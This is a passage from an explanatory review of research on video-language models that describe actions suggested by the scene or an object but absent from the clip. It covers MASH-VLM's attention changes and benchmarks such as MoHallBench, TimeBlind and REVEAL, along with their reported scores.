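MASH-VLM is designed to keep the scene and the action separate inside the language model. A language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers, and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. Bae and colleagues made two kinds of token from the features that CLIP computes for each frame. Spatial tokens are averages of the features over time, which keep the layout of the picture but lose most of the movement. Temporal tokens summarise each whole frame and the differences between neighbouring frames.

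They then changed the language model in two ways:

1. Spatial and temporal tokens can't attend to each other. The tokens of the question can attend to both.
2. The two kinds of token get matching position numbers. Language models number their tokens in order, and the tokens of a question may attend too much to whatever comes just before them, which is normally the spatial tokens. In MASH-VLM, half of the position information follows the usual order and the other half puts both kinds at the same distance from the question.

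Separating the attention raised the average on UNSCENE from 42.1% to 45.4%, but blocking attention in only one direction did not help. Adding the new position numbers raised the average further, to 57.9%. On MVBench, a general test of video understanding, separation made almost no difference (55.4% to 55.5%), while the position numbers added two points. The paper does not break down either gain by question type, so it is unclear whether either change helped with actions in unusual places.

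### Other tests of what the context suggests

UNSCENE is one of several tests of this kind. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on hallucination, meaning plausible answers that contradict the video. It lists 19 tests, five of which target actions or events that the context suggests. The table shows four of these. The fifth, FactVC, checks captions, and 38.3% of the errors it found were about actions.

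| Test | What misleads the model | Videos | Best score in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventHallusion | Events that usually happen in a scene, such as cooking in a kitchen | 400 | 91.9% (GPT-4o) |
| NOAH | The surrounding story, after an inserted clip contradicts it | about 9,000 | 66.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| VideoHallu | Expected outcomes, in generated videos such as one of a watermelon that stays whole after a shot | 987 | 57.7 (a specially trained model) |
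| RoadSocial | Road scenes, with questions about collisions that didn't happen | 13,200 | 69.8 (GPT-4o) |

The scores use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. GPT-4o's score of 91.9% suggests that a strong model can resist many scene-based suggestions. The UNSCENE table lists only openly available models, so it may overstate the problem for stronger models.

### MoHallBench: actions that the object suggests

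Bae and colleagues relied on GPT-4 Turbo to guess which actions a scene suggests. *MoHallBench* measures this from the labels of the Charades videos instead, using the pointwise mutual information of each object o and verb v:

PMI(o, v) = log( P(v | o) / P(v) )

where P(v | o) is the share of interactions with the object that use the verb, and P(v) is the verb's share of all interactions. Charades has 543 labelled interactions with refrigerators, of which 306, or 56%, are opening. Opening makes up about 6% of interactions with all objects. The ratio is therefore about 9.3, and its natural logarithm is 2.23.

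A verb that is equally common with every object has a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero with each of them, however frequent it is. Grasping makes up 80% of interactions with doorknobs and is rare with other objects, so its PMI with doorknobs is high, at 6.16.

For the questions about objects, the researchers chose clips that show one of the less frequent actions for the object. They then asked about an action that is frequent with the object and has a positive PMI but does not occur in the clip. For example, a question might ask about drinking when someone only puts a cup down. They did the same for 15 kinds of room. Another group of questions asks about actions that usually come just before or after the one in the clip, and a further group uses sports clips that stop before the end, such as a dive without the entry into the water. The test also includes questions about similar-looking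 actions, and has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions in total.

Each yes/no question comes in two wordings, one asking whether the video shows the action and the other whether it shows no one doing it. The ten models are all openly available and have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first two score columns below are for Perception-LM, one of the models best at rejecting missing actions, averaged over the two wordings. The last column requires correct answers to both wordings, for both a clip with the action and one without it.

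| What suggests the missing action | Perception-LM, action shown | Perception-LM, action missing | All four answers right, best of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 79.8% | 50.8% | 18.5% |
| Scene | 86.1% | 73.3% | 46.2% |
| Neighbouring action | 87.3% | 41.9% | 15.8% |
| First part of a sports movement | 83.4% | 37.4% | 9.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |

All ten models were better at recognising that an action was absent when the scene suggested it than when an object did. This may be because the videos come from Charades, which was filmed in homes, where most rooms are weak clues to the action. Cooking makes up only 4% of the actions in Charades kitchens, whereas sitting makes up 97% of interactions with chairs. A test with basketball courts and ski slopes might give the opposite result.

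Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the scene suggested an action that did not occur, Qwen2.5-VL answered 85.7% of the plain questions correctly but 0.2% of the negated ones. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, scored 11.6% and 66.0%. On the plain questions alone, the newer model would have appeared about seven times as accurate as the older one.

### When expectations mislead most

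Further experiments with Qwen3-VL confirm that common pairings of actions with objects or scenes mislead it. The model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly when the missing action was among the least frequent for the object, and 22.9% when it was among the most frequent. In the same comparison for scenes, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 48.6%.

Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on actions with a high PMI, which are the ones an object specifically suggests. Among the actions that are frequent with an object but missing from the clip, it rejected 67.3% of those with a high PMI, 21.9% of those with a medium PMI and 30.3% of those with a low one. The researchers suggest that a specific action such as drinking needs clear visual confirmation, while a general one such as picking something up fits almost any clip. The Charades annotators may also have left out some general actions that occur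 in the clips briefly or in part.

With more frames, Qwen3-VL got better at recognising actions that were shown, but it also became more likely to say that a plausible but missing action had happened. When the number of frames from each clip increased from 2 to 128, its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 76.4% on questions about actions that were shown and fell from 73.8% to 43.9% on questions about missing actions.

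The clearest case of over-inference is diving. The researchers cut videos of dives short at different points and asked whether the diver enters the water. Qwen3-VL was right 80.4% of the time when it saw the first 10% of the dive, but 0.5% of the time when it saw the first 70%, which ends with the diver still in the air.

Free descriptions and yes/no questions can give different results. When asked to describe the shortened sports clips, Tarsier2 mentioned the missing ending in 5.7% of cases, compared with 36% to 67% for the other models. But when a question named the missing ending, it answered correctly only 30.1% of the time. A model that rarely makes up an action by itself may still accept one that a question suggests.

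### TimeBlind: the same things at different speeds or in a different order

A model can also fail without any misleading context, because it can't follow the movement. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 600 pairs of videos that show the same people, objects and places and differ only in timing. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each differs between the videos. The main score counts a pair only if the model gets all four answers right.

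GPT-5 wrote descriptions of possible video pairs and the questions to go with them. The researchers then recorded 58% of the videos themselves, took 24% from the web and made the rest in simulators. Two annotators reviewed every pair and had to agree that the videos differed only in the intended way. The videos last 8.5 seconds on average.

Li and colleagues checked for shortcuts by giving GPT-5 less than the full video.

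| Input | Single answers right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Full video, one frame per second | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| No video | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Frames in random order | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |

The three controls score below random guessing on the strict measure, as expected, because a model without the video tends to answer a question the same way for both clips, and one of those answers must be wrong. Their accuracy on single answers is close to 50%, which is good evidence that neither the wording nor the static content reveals the answers. GPT-5 therefore gets its 46.3% by using the order of the frames, but it is still 52 points below the human score.

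Part of that gap may come from the frame rate. At one frame per second, a model gets about eight pictures of a typical clip, while the human viewers presumably watched ordinary video. At five frames per second, GPT-5 rose to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 48.2% to 56.2%. Both scores fell at ten frames per second, so the lack of frames explains only a small part of the gap. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score by 3.3 points, or six pairs, on a sample of 180 pairs.

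The strict score also covers more than naming actions. A third of the pairs differ in the event, such as opening instead of closing, and these are the closest to action recognition. Another third differ in properties such as speed or force, and the rest differ in how several events relate, such as which one caused another.

| Model | All pairs | Event | Speed, force and similar | Relations between events |
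|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 49.5% | 37.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 58.3% | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters | 31.2% | 55.4% | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 25.8% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% |

Molmo2, a small open model, scored within three points of GPT-5 on events and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The large closed models lead overall because of their scores in the other two categories.

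The newest closed models with scores on any of these tests are GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.6% overall), all from 2025. None of the papers on UNSCENE, MoHallBench or TimeBlind includes a frontier model of late 2026, nor does the survey, which covers research up to January 2026. The 2025 scores probably understate what the newest models can do, because models have improved quickly on this kind of question. On TimeBlind, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2%.

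### The video encoder or the language model

We can't tell from these scores where an error arises. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested answered one question correctly for both videos less often than it answered both questions correctly for one video. They conclude that text patterns mislead models more often than what is in the picture does. But a model will also give the same answer for both videos if its encoder produces nearly identical numbers for them, so the result fits either explanation.

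Blank videos can show when a model is answering from text alone. REVEAL, the test introduced in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, pairs some of its questions about the order of cooking steps with ten seconds of black frames. The correct answer is that the video doesn't show the order, and any other answer must have come from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 9.3% of the time and GPT-5-nano 56.8%, compared with 100% for people.

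Making up answers for a blank screen doesn't prove that a model will also rely on expectations when there is something to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up such answers but used real videos fairly well, getting 69.1% right on cooking videos with the steps in an unusual order. GPT-5-nano didn't make up answers for the blank screen, but it got only 24.5% right on the cooking videos. Across the six models in this test, 56% to 70% of errors were cases where the model gave the usual cooking order, compared with 2.6% for people.

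Researchers can examine an open model more directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers at one stage of the network. If the probe can tell whether a video runs forwards or backwards, that information is present at that stage. In Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, a probe on the video encoder's output got the direction right 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes in the language model got 67.9% at the ninth layer but 51.4% at the eighteenth. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the direction and then overrides it with its expectations. However, the probes in the language model used only the last token of the video, so the later layers may have moved the information to other tokens.

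Camera movement gave the opposite result. The probe had to choose between zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right. On the encoder's output it was right only 39.3% of the time, against 25% by chance, and it did no better at later stages. No change to the language model could recover information that the encoder never passed on. In a related experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of questions correctly when the quarters of a picture were shown one after another, and 76% when they were shown side by side in a single frame, so it had trouble combining evidence across frames.

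These findings don't fit the survey's explanation very well. Huang and colleagues attribute errors about the order and direction of visible events mainly to encoders that lose motion information, and made-up events mainly to language priors. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, the encoder does represent direction and the information fades later, so the type of error doesn't reliably indicate its source. MASH-VLM is further evidence that some errors arise after the encoder, because changes to the language model alone raised its score on UNSCENE by nearly 16 points.

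Video models that don't generate text can also make errors because of static cues. *TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) reports that VideoCLIP-XL, a contrastive video model, labels people swinging on something as "climbing tree" when trees are visible. The paper's method finds such cues automatically. It groups similar frames, such as those with trees, and measures how much less accurate the model is on a class when such a frame is present. It then repeats a single frame to fill a whole clip, as SCUFO does, and measures how confident the model is in the wrong label. On 101 models trained to rely on known cues, the method was 28.6% better than the closest alternative.

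*CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) trains video language models not to rely on what they expect to happen. From one frame of a real video, a language model proposes several actions that could plausibly follow, and image and video generators turn each into a short clip. The clips show the same place, people and objects, and only the action differs. In 70% of the 26,167 training examples, the model learns to rate an answer as more likely when shown the clip it matches than when shown one it doesn't. This penalises a model that gives the same answer whatever the video shows. In the other 30%, the model sees one clip and learns to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. Training on these examples made Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 better at naming actions and putting them in order, and both improved on most existing hallucination tests, including EventHallusion.
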